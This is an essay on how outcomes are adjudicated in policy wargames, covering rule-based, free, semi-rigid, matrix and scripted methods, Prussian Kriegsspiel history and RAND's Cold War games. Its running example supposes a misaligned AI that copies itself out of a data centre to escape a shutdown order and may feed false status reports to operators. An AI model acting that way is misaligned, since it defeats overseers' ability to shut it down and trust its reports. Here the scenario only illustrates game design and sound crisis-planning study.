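# Free-form, matrix and rules-based adjudication in policy wargames

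## What adjudication is and how it can be done

A policy wargame is an exercise in which people play the roles of governments, companies or other bodies in an imagined crisis, make decisions, and deal with the consequences. Armies have played wargames in their modern form since the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Ministries, think tanks and researchers now also use them to study problems that don't involve a battlefield, such as races between AI developers and crises in which people lose control of an AI system.

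A policy wargame starts with a scenario that gives the date, who holds what and what has just gone wrong. Players, usually in teams, each have a role and some goals. They play in turns, and a turn can represent anything from a few hours to several years. In each turn, every team discusses what to do, decides and hands in its actions, often on a form that also has space for its reasons and the result it hopes for. The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* calls this form a "move sheet". Somebody then has to work out what happens as a result.

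That last step is adjudication, and the person or team that does it is the umpire, though some games use the term facilitator, game master, control or white cell. A game needs this step because players don't fully determine the results of their actions. If a team writes "we blockade the port", whether ships still get through also depends on the other teams, on facts that nobody at the table controls, and on luck. Players need to know the resulting situation before they can start the next turn. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* includes consequences in its definition of a wargame, in which people "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions".

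Adjudication can take a lot of work. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the Naval War College, in which he described Global 14B, a large game held there. Players submitted an average of 683 separate orders per move, and the umpires condensed these into 214 pieces of feedback. A schedule of two moves a day leaves two hours for adjudication.

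Players want a believable outcome quickly. People who study the game afterwards want the reasoning behind each move and enough detail to trace an odd result to its source, according to course notes in the Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*. A replay of the events rarely supplies either, so it helps to ask what record a method leaves as well as how it reaches a result.

### One order under five methods

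In the third turn of a hypothetical game about an AI crisis, the government team orders a company to shut down a data centre because a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers never intended) may be running there. If the AI is there, at least two questions need settling: whether the company complies, and whether the AI has already copied itself somewhere else.

Rigid adjudication, also called rules-based adjudication, determines outcomes using written rules, tables, dice or a computer model. Suppose a government orders a company to shut down an AI, and two rules apply. The company complies with an emergency order on a roll of 3 or more on a six-sided die, or 2 or more if a court backs the order. An AI at a site with medium security has already copied itself out on a roll of 1 or 2. The government has a court order, so the chance of compliance is 5/6. The chance that the AI is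 still confined to the building is 4/6, so the chance of a clean shutdown is 5/6 × 4/6, or about 56 per cent. The umpire rolls a 4 and then a 2, which means the company complies but the AI has already copied itself out. Anyone with a record of the two rules, the inputs and the two rolls can reproduce the ruling, but that record doesn't include a reason for setting the chance of escape under medium security at one in three.

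Free adjudication, or free-form, relies on the umpire's own judgement. An umpire who used to be a regulator might rule that the company's lawyers stall for nine hours, that the AI uses those hours to copy itself, and that the government finds out only when a site abroad starts drawing power nobody can explain. That answer is richer than the table could give, and it sets the players a better problem. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, says the method's strength is that an umpire can deal with situations that no game system anticipated. However, it takes time and labour, and it exposes the game to the umpire's opinions and biases. How much is recorded depends on the umpire's habits, and at worst the record contains only the ruling.

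In semi-rigid adjudication, a table or model gives a provisional outcome, which the umpire may change. The dice again show 4 and 2, but in turn two the company's engineers cut the site's links to the outside network, which the table doesn't account for. The umpire therefore overrules the second roll, and the AI remains at the site. If the umpire records the table's result, the change and the reason for it, later readers can see how often the rulings departed from the rules, and in whose favour.

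In a matrix game, the players supply the arguments. Suppose the government team argues that its order to shut down a site running an AI should work: the law allows it, the company's own staff support it, and the electricity supplier can cut the power from outside. Another team objects that hospitals run on the same machines, and that the operators may be getting their status reports from the AI itself. The umpire weighs these arguments and puts the chance of success at 65 per cent. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study of how the method of adjudication affects rulings, has a rule for converting odds into a target on a twenty-sided die: subtract the percentage from 100, divide by 5, round, and add 1. For 65 per cent the target is 8, so the order succeeds on a roll of 8 or more, which covers 13 of the 20 faces. The die shows 6 and the order fails. The written record consists of the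 arguments, the odds and the roll. It is good evidence of what the participants believed about shutdowns, but weaker evidence of how a real shutdown would go.

The handbooks classify matrix games differently. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes them as consensus among the players, while Turnitsa has the referee set the probability after the arguments. The UK Ministry of Defence lists consensus as a separate method, in which players and umpires settle the outcome by collective opinion. The U.S. Naval War College makes a further distinction between closed adjudication, in which umpires work out the result among themselves, and open adjudication, in which they do so in front of the players and with their help.

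In a scripted turn, the organisers decide what happens before the game, so nobody rules on the players' order. Turn four, written a month earlier, opens with the data centre offline and copies of the AI running in three countries. The government team reads the same page whether it ordered the shutdown, delayed, or sent in the army. The record consists of that page and notes of what the players said before reading it. The nearest standard term is the U.S. Naval War College's "single-sided game", in which a control group presents prepared events to one team of players. In the related "1½-sided" game, the control group writes the events during play to force particular decisions on the team, so the players' earlier actions can at least influence what they face next.

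An exercise made up entirely of scripted turns does not seem to meet NATO's definition of a wargame, because the players face consequences that somebody chose for them and never those of their own decisions. The boundary matters most for seminar games, which are guided discussions of a scenario and include many of the events that organisers call tabletop exercises. In some seminar games, experts discuss what an action would lead to and the game continues from there, while in others the discussion ends and the players receive the next prepared page. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the political scientist Rex Brynen, who says that the second kind has "no causal interactivity" and is a structured discussion that should not be called a seminar game.

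### Written and unwritten rules

Pellegrino argues, in Burns and colleagues' account of his talk, that rigid and free umpires both apply rules. A rigid umpire's rules are explicit (instructions, checklists, combat tables, algorithms), while a free umpire's are implicit, built up from the expert's own experience. The former regulator who gave the lawyers nine hours, for example, was applying something like "companies litigate before they comply", learned on past cases. That is a good rule, but nobody else can read it, another expert will have a different one, and it may not fit the case at hand. Pellegrino acknowledged that even naval officers' experience is limited, since they practise in peacetime against a theory of war and have little experience of fighting off twenty bombers at sea. Experts also have little experience of shutting down a data centre while an AI inside it resists.

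Writing a rule down moves some of the judgement from the umpire to the game's designer, as the Australian Defence Force notes point out about printed strength ratings for military units. How much this matters depends on what evidence the designer had. The tables in the Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, which games out naval combat in the Pacific, draw on exercises, weapons tests and intelligence assessments. The one-in-three chance that the AI has got out of the data centre was made up without any such evidence. But because the rule is written down, a critic can challenge that number, argue for one in six instead, and work out that the chance of a clean shutdown rises from 56 to 69 per cent. A critic can't challenge an umpire's ruling of nine hours for the lawyers in the same way unless the umpire has explained where the nine hours came from.

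### Chance is a separate choice

Turnitsa treats the formality of the rules and the amount of randomness as two separate dimensions, although people often picture rules-based games as dice games and free games as games without dice. In Turnitsa's example from naval gunnery, a gun fires 100 rounds, each with a 0.25 chance of hitting. A fully written rule can be deterministic and always award 25 hits, or it can be stochastic and draw the number of hits at random, in which case the result will lie between 21 and 29 about seven times in ten.

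Turnitsa adds that the distinction has no application to free adjudication, there being no system for the randomness to enter. That seems too strict. An umpire with no rulebook can still say "65 per cent" and reach for a die, and his own description of matrix games has a referee doing just that. All four combinations exist:

| | No die | A die decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | An order with a court behind it always takes effect | An order with a court behind it takes effect on 2 or more |
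| Umpire's judgement | The umpire says that the company complies | The umpire says "65 per cent" and rolls |

Using the average result instead of rolling dice may not matter much for gunfire, since 25 hits is a fair stand-in for 23 or 28. But a shutdown with a 56 per cent chance of being clean can't be averaged in the same way, so a designer who wants no dice has to round it up to a success. Every government with a court order then gets a clean shutdown in every run (one playing of the game from start to finish), and players never face the outcomes that make up the other 44 per cent. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of a similar effect when umpires steer results towards the average, because the game stops showing how exposed a plan is to bad luck.

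### Three senses of reproducibility

The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames "are not reproducible" because players choose differently even from the same starting point, and because chance also affects the outcome. NATO Allied Command Transformation says the same. This is true of whole runs, but it does not distinguish between three things that a method of adjudication can provide separately.

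One property is *same situation*, meaning that every group faces the same problem. Scripted turns guarantee this throughout the game. The other methods guarantee it only for the opening turn, after which one group may be dealing with an offline data centre and another with a lawsuit. Anyone who wants to compare how ten groups of officials would respond to an escaped AI therefore has a good reason to script the escape.

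*Same ruling* means that the same action in the same circumstances gets the same outcome. A written rule guarantees this unless it uses dice, in which case it guarantees only the same odds. How often a free umpire repeats a ruling has to be measured, and Epstein did so with AI systems as the umpires. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on 378 logged actions from nine runs of an exercise about an AI security incident, then later ruled on them again with every die roll held fixed. The second time, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication, compared with 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. Epstein had no human panel rule on the same actions, so the percentages don't carry over to people. Human umpires are probably also more consistent under semi-rigid adjudication, though, because starting from a printed number leaves them less room to vary. A consistent ruling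 isn't necessarily a better one, since a bad number in a table will be applied every time.

The third sense, *same finding*, means that another team reaches the same conclusion, and it is the one a policymaker cares about. It depends heavily on how many rulings support the conclusion. In the exercise that Epstein re-examined, one published finding was that a later generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work. That finding rested on 15 rulings, and the number of runs that showed it changed each time an AI umpire ruled on the actions again. Another finding rested on 190 rulings, and across four such repeats it disappeared from only one run. If a report's evidence that shutdown orders come too late is one umpire's ruling of nine hours in one run, the conclusion mostly reflects that umpire's judgement. Ruling again on old actions is also a weaker test than running a new game with new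 people. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends running several games, perhaps with other players, scenarios or starting conditions, before drawing a firm conclusion.

Any one of the three senses can easily hold without the others. For example, ten groups can work through an identical script, with no rulings that could vary, and two analysts can still draw opposite conclusions from the recordings about what the groups would have done.

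### Rigour, realism and teaching

Analytic rigour in a wargame means that an outsider can check the conclusions against the record. It is separate from realism, which means that the game world behaves as the real one would, and from whether the players learn anything. The invented table for the data centre allows that kind of checking, but it may be quite unrealistic. Officials might learn more about the limits of their emergency powers from the nine-hour stall than from any table, but the stall would leave an analyst very little to check.

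Organisers match the adjudication method to the game's purpose, but not all in the same way. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook*, from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, pairs analytical games with rigid rules and realistic data, and reserves matrix and seminar games for events that give players experience in deciding and cooperating. The Naval War College's major analytic games, by contrast, rely heavily on expert judgement, because there is often no rule set worth following strictly at the level of fleets and governments. Philip Dupree told the same 2022 forum that, at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, a game meant to discover something new needs only plausible outcomes, while a game meant to test a settled concept needs very detailed adjudication. He added that the laboratory seldom runs games of the second kind.

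Players tend to demand realism, but NATO Allied Command Transformation is wary of it. A game is an abstract model that will never fully copy the world, and trying to make it "realistic" can ruin it by drawing attention away from the decisions. The umpire needs players and sponsors to trust the results. But that trust can mislead people who have to act on the results, because a confident umpire with a plausible story can earn it without being right.

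## The Prussian Kriegsspiel: from tables and dice to the umpire's judgement

*Kriegsspiel* is the German word for "wargame", and in English it usually means the games the Prussian army used to train officers in the nineteenth century. The terms "rigid" and "free" come from an argument about these games. Until the 1870s, their best-known rulebooks settled combat with dice and tables. Then two officers, Jakob Meckel and Julius von Verdy du Vernois, complained that the tables hindered the games, and Verdy du Vernois proposed letting the umpire decide the outcome of every fight.

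The Prussian Kriegsspiel was mostly the work of Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, a lieutenant in the Prussian artillery, who published it in 1824. His father had designed an earlier version, which the king sponsored in 1812. But Wintjes, in *Kriegsspieler of the Month*, calls the son the real inventor because he replaced the chess-like board with a topographical map and put an umpire between the players. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, finds that the father's game also had an umpire, usually a senior officer, who could forbid moves he thought unrealistic.

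### How a turn worked in 1824

The umpire begins by writing a "general idea", which gives both sides the position of the main forces and a reason to fight. Each commander then hands in a written plan with his intended manoeuvre, his orders to units and to the other players on his side, and where he wants his troops to end up. According to Vego's *German War Gaming* (2012), Reisswitz recommended four players a side. He also wanted at least two umpires, one to move the troops and the other to work out attacks and record losses.

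Only the umpire touches the pieces. He reads the players' orders and moves small red and blue blocks across a 1:8,000 map. Each turn represents two minutes of battle. He puts a block on the map only when the enemy could see the troops it represents, and keeps track of the rest himself. A commander may therefore march past a regiment hidden behind a wood without learning that it was there.

Messages also go through the umpire, who delays them. In a later version of the rules, a messenger gallops 900 paces per turn over short distances, so a warning from a patrol 1,800 paces away arrives two turns late.

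When troops fire or charge, the umpire looks at their type and number, the range and the ground, and throws dice. He uses a table to convert the throw into a loss in points, which he adds up on a separate sheet. Once a force has lost enough points, he takes a block off the map. He then gives each commander only the news that would have reached him by then, and the next turn starts.

Reisswitz said that his casualty figures came from real data. Around 1820 the army posted him to the commission that tested new artillery, which gave him access to the results of test firings going back to the early 1810s. But Carl von Decker later revised the rules because some of the weapon effects were too unrealistic. Nobody knows why they were wrong. Wintjes suggests that the test firings may have been flawed, or that Reisswitz may have miscalculated or made up some of the numbers.

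Test firings can measure how many shots hit a target at 400 paces, but not whether a battalion that has just lost fifty men will keep advancing or which side will win a bayonet fight. The claim to real data therefore applies at best to the fire tables, and the odds for close combat probably came from somebody's judgement.

### One attack, with the figures

A lieutenant named von Tschischwitz published a revised game in 1862, with ordinary six-sided dice and new tables for breech-loading rifles. Too Fat Lardies' *Kriegsspiel 1862* is an English edition for modern players. Its editor, Richard Clarke, amended the translation heavily, so the details may not all be Tschischwitz's, but it does show how the rules worked.

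Suppose a Red battalion of about 1,000 men attacks an equally strong Blue battalion across open ground, with both in extended order (a loose line rather than a column). Half of the Blue battalion fires when Red is 300 paces away. The fire table has separate columns for "good effect" (fire at massed troops in clear view) and "bad effect" (fire at scattered troops or troops in cover). Red is scattered but in clear view, so the umpire has to choose between them. On a roll of 5, Red loses 46 points under good effect and 27 under bad effect. Each point stands for four men in an extended line, so the umpire's choice decides whether Red takes 184 casualties or 108.

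The assault that follows is one of the edition's worked examples. Equal numbers mean even odds, which the rules call Die I. Infantry attacking infantry in the open loses 4 "index points" unless another force attacks the enemy's flank at the same time. Each point moves the odds down one row, so the umpire uses Die V, or 4 to 1 against Red. He rolls a 3, which means Red is "defeated" and loses 18 points, or 72 men, while Blue loses half as many. Red's battalion now needs four turns before it can defend itself and eight before it can attack again.

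A player who studies this result learns that if Red had also attacked Blue's flank, it would have lost 1 index point instead of 4, and its chance of success would have been two in five instead of one in five.

### Where the rigid umpire used his own judgement

In the attack above, the umpire already makes one free ruling, on whether the fire had good or bad effect, and could easily have to make another. The rules deduct a further index point from troops that fire has "lightly shaken", which would cut Red's chance to one in six, but the umpire decides when troops are shaken.

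In another example from the 1862 rules, two Red cavalry squadrons attack three Blue ones, and Blue has odds of 2 to 1 on numbers alone. The umpire deducts a point from Blue because he has marked its squadrons as lightly shaken, and he gives Red a point for better ground. These two judgements make the odds even, reducing Blue's chance of winning from 67 to 50 per cent before the die is rolled. Blue then loses the roll.

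The umpire also decides how far troops can see in bad weather, how wide a road is when the map doesn't show it, and which company to remove when the losses add up. He can settle a long fight over an unimportant village with a single throw. Vego writes that Reisswitz's rules of 1824 covered virtually every contingency. The 1862 rulebook is slimmer and drops some technical matter, such as the work of engineers, so the umpire of 1824 may have had fewer gaps to fill. But the umpire's power to forbid moves goes back to 1812, and running the game always took more than looking up numbers.

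### Meckel's complaints

The game spread slowly at first. The commander of one infantry regiment treasured the set almost as much as the regimental flag, but the regiment gave up the game after a session ended in a drunken brawl. Interest rose after 1860 and grew faster after Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871. One bibliography that Schuurman consulted lists no German publications on wargames in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s. Many of the new writers were unhappy with the rules.

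Meckel, a first lieutenant who had fought against France, set out the complaints most systematically in his *Studien über das Kriegsspiel* of 1873. He thought the rules kept the umpire from passing on his own understanding of war, which made the job unattractive. They also treated every fight the same way, whatever its particular circumstances. Calculating losses in detail slowed the game and added little realism. Bored or incapable umpires often ran the games, which made play even more mechanical.

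In Meckel's main example, three Red platoons attack across open ground against two Blue platoons in a good defensive position. Red loses a third of its men on the way. The two sides are then equal in number, so under the traditional rules Red still has a good chance of winning. Meckel considered this absurd, because the attackers' morale would give way long before they had lost one man in three. A young officer who learned from such results would enter his first battle with "a world of illusions".

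The example is somewhat unfair to the 1862 rules, which, at least as Too Fat Lardies print them, penalise a frontal attack over open ground and let the umpire mark troops as shaken. Meckel's stronger point is that the old games resolved a whole attack with a single calculation, without assessing the men's condition partway through.

His remedy was to resolve combat step by step. After each round, the umpire considers the troops' physical condition and morale, picks the table column with the odds that fit, and rolls the dice to decide the result. If Red's losses are climbing, the umpire lowers its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest".

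This is close to semi-rigid adjudication, in which an umpire can overrule a table after the roll, when he can see exactly whom he is helping. Meckel's umpire commits himself before the roll, so he can tilt the odds towards the side he favours but can't rescue it from a bad throw. Historians disagree about how to classify Meckel. Vego counts him among the advocates of free play, while noting that he kept the rules for the effects of fire. Schuurman classes his game as rigid.

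Schuurman also points out that Meckel's remedy did not address one of his own complaints, that the game was slow. Consulting the table several times per attack takes longer than consulting it once, so the game probably became more realistic but even slower.

### Verdy du Vernois drops the dice

Verdy du Vernois had headed the intelligence section of the Prussian General Staff during the war with France. His *Beitrag zum Kriegsspiel* ("Contribution to the Wargame") of 1876 eliminated combat tables, dice and detailed rules, leaving the umpire to assess the situation and decide who won.

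Verdy du Vernois's practical reason was that beginners struggled with the tables and the calculation of losses, which kept many officers away from the game. He also had a precedent in the staff ride, an exercise in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops by written order. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff from 1857 to 1888, decided the outcomes on his staff rides from experience, without dice. Verdy du Vernois saw that the same method would work indoors with a map in place of the terrain.

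Much of Reisswitz's game survived this change. The two sides still sat in separate rooms, received a general idea and a mission, and learned of the enemy only when the umpire decided the troops had come within sight of each other. The umpire still used a ruler to measure how far units had marched, but matches could stand in for the special blocks.

Sources differ on the use of dice. The International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, from a modern club, describes an umpire who either sets odds for an ordinary die or uses no die at all. Schuurman says Verdy du Vernois abandoned dice entirely. Verdy du Vernois's *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre*, the French translation of 1877, supports Schuurman, since its subtitle offers an example of operations "without the aid of tables or dice".

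Verdy du Vernois wanted umpires to explain their rulings. On a staff ride the umpire had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards, and wargame umpires took on the same duty. His book demonstrates this through one invented game near Leipzig, in which an eastern detachment of two battalions, two cavalry squadrons and a battery has to guard its division's flank and scout the town of Zwenkau. He describes each order and ruling, and often adds what the commander should have done instead. A free game described this fully leaves a much better record than a list of die rolls, although few umpires would have had time to write in such detail about every game.

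The idea predated the book of 1876. Verdy du Vernois said his own wargame club had made similar changes nearly twenty years earlier, and an anonymous author in Zürich had published a free wargame in 1840. Meckel noticed that players had long been "emancipating themselves from the rules". The book therefore partly gave official approval to what experienced groups already did when the tables annoyed them.

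Relying on the umpire's judgement also suited the way the army wanted its officers to think. Under mission tactics (*Auftragstaktik*), a commander sets the goal and leaves his subordinates to choose the means. Meckel described war as a practical art and the ideal umpire as a kind of artist. Schuurman argues that an officer who has to judge each situation for himself gets better practice from an umpire who does the same than from one who reads results from a table.

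### Objections to the free umpire

Writers at the time saw that free play needed very good umpires. Some thought it suited the General Staff, while officers in ordinary regiments would do better with the rigid game. This conflicts with Verdy du Vernois's aim of helping people who were put off by the tables. A beginner can play more easily without the tables, but he can't umpire, because he would need to know already what an umpire could once look up.

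A weak umpire damages a rigid game too, as Meckel had complained, but players in a rigid game can appeal to the printed rules, while those in a free game can only disagree with the umpire. If the umpire of a rigid game forgets that Red attacked from the flank, for example, the players can show afterwards that the odds should have been 3 to 2 against Red instead of 4 to 1.

Rank made it harder for umpires to rely on their own judgement. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* describes umpires who felt obliged to give way when a player outranked them. It is more comfortable for a captain to show a colonel a printed result than to tell him that, in the captain's opinion, his attack has failed. By the end of the century, a bad performance in a wargame could ruin an officer's career.

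Deference is also a problem when the senior officer runs the game himself. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 to 1906, used staff rides and wargames to rehearse his own war plans. From 1897 he gamed an invasion of France through neutral Belgium, and according to Vego these games routinely ended with the French army surrounded. He never considered the political and economic consequences of marching through Belgium in these games. The results don't prove that anyone made a biased ruling, because a good plan should also win. But a staff officer who thought the French would escape had to tell the author of the plan. Full documentation survives for only one of Schlieffen's wargames, that of 1905, so nobody can check how most of these victories came about.

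As rigid play grew more competitive, players began to exploit the rules instead of studying war, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. It's difficult to exploit an umpire's unwritten rules, although a player can still learn what a particular umpire likes.

Before 1914, the German and Russian general staffs both used free wargames to test a campaign in East Prussia much like the one they soon fought there, and they drew similar conclusions. Only the Germans acted on the lessons, which is one explanation historians give for their victory at Tannenberg. The agreement between two rival staffs supports free play more strongly than one staff reaching the same finding twice would. It doesn't show that free play was better than rigid play, because nobody ran the same campaign with tables to compare.

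### What later games kept

Most German wargames after 1876 followed Verdy du Vernois, and other armies also adopted the free game. Farrand Sayre, an American officer, recommended it to his countrymen because the Germans had found rigid play "too great a strain upon the patience". Rigid games continued, though, and much of what was called free play mixed the two.

The British Army's rules of 1896 left combat to the umpire's judgement but provided tables for marching speeds and for the width of ground that units occupy, according to Board Game Directory's catalogue entry, *Rules for the conduct of the war-game on a map 1896*. Verdy du Vernois's umpire had divided the work in much the same way, measuring marches with a ruler and judging the fighting himself. This division is sensible because a battalion covers about the same distance in two minutes whoever commands it, so a table saves effort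 and prevents arguments. Whether the battalion then takes a village depends on many more things, and Meckel had shown how badly a single number represented them. Modern semi-rigid games also bring back the combat table.

### A dispute among people who had seen the thing

Both camps assumed that someone knew what happens when infantry crosses open ground under fire. Reisswitz looked for the answer in test firings. Tschischwitz published his tables for the breech-loading rifle in 1862, before Prussia fought its three big wars with it, so some of his numbers must have been informed guesses. By the time Meckel and Verdy du Vernois wrote, many Prussian officers had been through such attacks or had seen what artillery does to a column, so they could reasonably trust their memory over a table made before those wars.

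An umpire could replace the table because he had better evidence than the person who had drawn it up. For the same reason, players seldom challenged the rulings of an umpire who had returned from the fighting in France.

That advantage did not last. The Naval Postgraduate School reports that as the veterans of the 1860s and 1870s gradually retired, the umpires who replaced them could not rule with the same credibility. The new umpires could still study the old battles and ask people who had been there, but an umpire can do neither for an event that has never happened.

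## RAND's two Cold War games and the rise of the seminar game

In the 1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation funded by the US Air Force, each built a game called the Cold War Game. In both games, a war could break out in which both sides used hydrogen bombs. Nobody had seen such a war, so no umpire could rule on one from experience. RAND's mathematicians fixed the possible moves in their game and computed the consequences. Its social scientists thought that design ridiculous. In their game, experts played governments and umpires ruled on what followed. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives.

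### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, saw a wargame as a substitute for experiments that nobody could carry out, such as dropping bombs on factories. Political experts could help build the model or supply its data, but once play began he wanted no "extraneous intuitive judgment". A player was to act as "something like an analogue computer", taking in a situation and putting out a decision. If one player followed a set strategy for the United States and the others reacted as real countries would, the outcome should predict that strategy's results.

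The game reduced the world to 19 countries and their economies to five commodities. Each player represented a centre of power, not a single country, and tried to gain control of countries through trade, alliances, threats and bribes. Players could also sabotage armies, start strikes, overthrow governments, acquire foreign bases, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. They played for two weeks, moving chips and pegs on boards that everyone could see.

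One table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack. If nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its armed forces. Otherwise it lost 30, 15 and 15 per cent. (The surviving papers don't make clear when a third, heavier set of losses applied.) If two equal countries exchanged attacks in the same year, the one that struck first lost 30 per cent of its capital, while the other lost half its capital and twice as many people and forces. A player who expected an attack therefore did better by attacking first.

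In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, in charge of a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

Emery thinks the game's abstraction made this easy. The players knew the losses in advance, as percentages, and nothing in the game made them feel the horror of what they were doing. He concedes that the cause isn't certain and that some players may simply have been testing the limits. The loss table suggests a more mundane explanation, that players struck first because they saw that the rules rewarded it. However, the minutes that record the hydrogen bomb opening are from May 1954 and the table comes from papers of 1955, so that round may have used other numbers.

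The social scientists objected to the game at the time. The only political scientist among the players complained that it allowed no real political action. Helmer answered that it was full of political action, if politics is a struggle for power, and that he had never aimed for realism in the details. Paul Kecskemeti, one of the social scientists, had argued in 1952, before either game existed, that even the most quantitative social science starts from data that someone has had to interpret. On that view, the game still rested on the judgement of whoever chose the 50 and 30 per cent figures.

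The mathematicians' game gave RAND no firm results about how leaders would behave. Helmer still hoped to build a proper model of world politics on the same structure, and his colleague Alexander Mood expected fast computers to handle many more factors. RAND later moved its formal games onto computers.

### Experts as governments

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes the game that the social scientists built instead. Teams played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, and could try anything a real government could do. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier did not set the consequences of any move in advance, so their game had none of the prescriptions that military gamers call "planning factors".

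They wanted to avoid the simplifying assumptions that a formal game needs. Joseph Goldsen, who worked on the game with them, argued more specifically that no single scale can score a move for all governments, because they value outcomes differently and over different lengths of time. An apparent defeat may also turn out to be fortunate ten years later. Goldsen accepted that giving up fixed rules had drawbacks, but thought the gain in realism more than made up for them.

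The game did have sixteen written rules, which Kecskemeti and Andrew Marshall drew up, but they covered procedure and let the umpires decide the consequences of moves. A player submitted each move in writing, with a date, and said which other players could know about it. The umpire could demand the reasons for the move and the results the player expected. He then checked whether it was feasible, meaning that the government had the legal power and the weapons to carry it out. The player could dispute his judgment, and the umpire recorded only the moves he accepted as feasible. The other players then had a set time to respond or pass, and a player who passed might have to explain why.

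The umpires also controlled information. They could leak all or part of a secret move to the opposing team, or pass on something false. They decided how foreign governments and the public reacted. A separate group, the Committee on Nature, introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines, riots, new technologies and the deaths of important people. Goldhamer thought that without this committee the game would reduce reality to what governments decided to do.

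Another rule allowed the umpire to return to an earlier date after a sequence had played out and restart from a different move or set of consequences. This partly answers the complaint that a free game follows only one path.

The social scientists played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two took a few days each, and the players spent much of that time working out the design. The third took half the working time of a dozen people for four weeks. The fourth took nearly all the working time of 13 people, including three senior State Department diplomats, for a month. That round alone required about a year of one expert's work, which helps explain why nobody ran the game many times.

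In one of the games, the Soviet team modernised its forces but kept its foreign policy peaceful. The European teams grew reluctant to spend heavily on defence, and they and the US team began to doubt the whole plan for a war in Europe. The French team's unstable government exasperated the US team, much as the real French government exasperated Washington.

No round escalated to the use of nuclear weapons. Emery attributes this to the game's realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions and engaged their moral intuitions, although neither game left any record of an explicit moral argument. Players did report feeling this weight. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that they felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

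But the instructions also made peace more likely. Every team except the American one had to do what it judged its government would really do, and in 1955 no government was using hydrogen bombs in war. The two games differed in their players, their instructions, what the teams could see of each other and how outcomes were decided, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of realism.

### What Goldhamer and Speier thought they had learned

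Goldhamer and Speier claimed three uses for political games: teaching the players, testing a strategy before it is tried in practice, and finding questions for further research.

The best evidence for the game's value is in teaching. Players reported a new sense of the pressure and uncertainty under which governments act, and Davison found that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. When he later ran a version of the game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a staunchly Democratic graduate student burst out that, for the first time in his life, he sympathised with the Republican Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles.

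For research questions, the best example is a discussion among the NATO teams about when the United States might share nuclear weapons with its European allies. Goldsen reported that people judged the resulting analysis one of the game's most useful products. The analysis came from specialists talking to each other under pressure, and its value doesn't depend on whether any ruling was right.

The claim that the game tested strategies is harder to accept. Goldhamer had written in 1954 that he was not trying to develop a quick and effective test of Cold War strategies. In the fourth round, one American diplomat and two RAND analysts played the Soviet government, and Speier was one of the three umpires. All the players had spent time in the countries they represented and knew many members of the ruling groups, so their guesses were better than most. Even so, a strategy's success in the game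 reflected the opinion of about half a dozen well-informed Americans.

### From team plans to the next scenario

The social scientists remained marginal at RAND, but their game spread. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official, took notice of Davison's game at MIT. In 1958 and 1959 he directed a game about the fall of the Polish government, with Kecskemeti's help, and he later ran many more. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, told the US Army War College that grown men playing such games still struck people as odd, although the military's own schools were already trying them.

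The Cold War suited the format. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a gaming blog, points out that the two superpowers mattered so much more than other countries that the umpires could play all the rest. A crisis would also move fast and involve the most senior leaders, so a small group in a room was a fair imitation of the real decision-makers.

By the 1960s the umpires usually worked as a "control team". In a typical turn, each playing team sat in its own room, read a scenario and agreed on a strategy. It then wrote down what it would do immediately and what it would do if the other side reacted in particular ways. The control team collected the plans, decided what would happen when the teams carried them out, and wrote a new scenario, set some days or weeks later, for the next turn.

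In an invented example, a game begins, like Bloomfield's, with the fall of the Polish government. The US team warns Moscow to stay out and puts an airborne division on alert. The Soviet team sends two divisions to the border, with orders to cross if the new Polish leaders quit the Soviet alliance. The control team then writes the next scenario, set five days later, in which Poland has quit the alliance, Soviet troops have crossed the border, and Polish units are firing on them outside Białystok.

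That short text contains at least three rulings: that the Poles would leave, that the American alert would not make Moscow reconsider, and that the Polish army would fight. The control team didn't have to give odds or reasons for any of them. RAND's original rules let a player dispute a ruling on feasibility before the umpire recorded the move, but a team that receives a finished scenario learns about the rulings only after they have become settled events in the game.

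The control team also has to give everyone something to decide, which tempts it to keep the crisis going. If the Soviet divisions had waited at the border and the Poles had backed down, the next turn would have been dull. People at RAND recognised that a game's design could affect what the players did. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) draws on three such games to discuss how a game's structure affects decisions, and how violence escalates in games compared with real crises.

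Officials played games of this type about Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency, the gaming office of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran Sigma I-64 over four days in April 1964 to test proposed American strategies in an escalating war. According to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*, the game had three teams of about 15 players, free adjudication and two moves. With only two moves, much depended on what the control team wrote between them.

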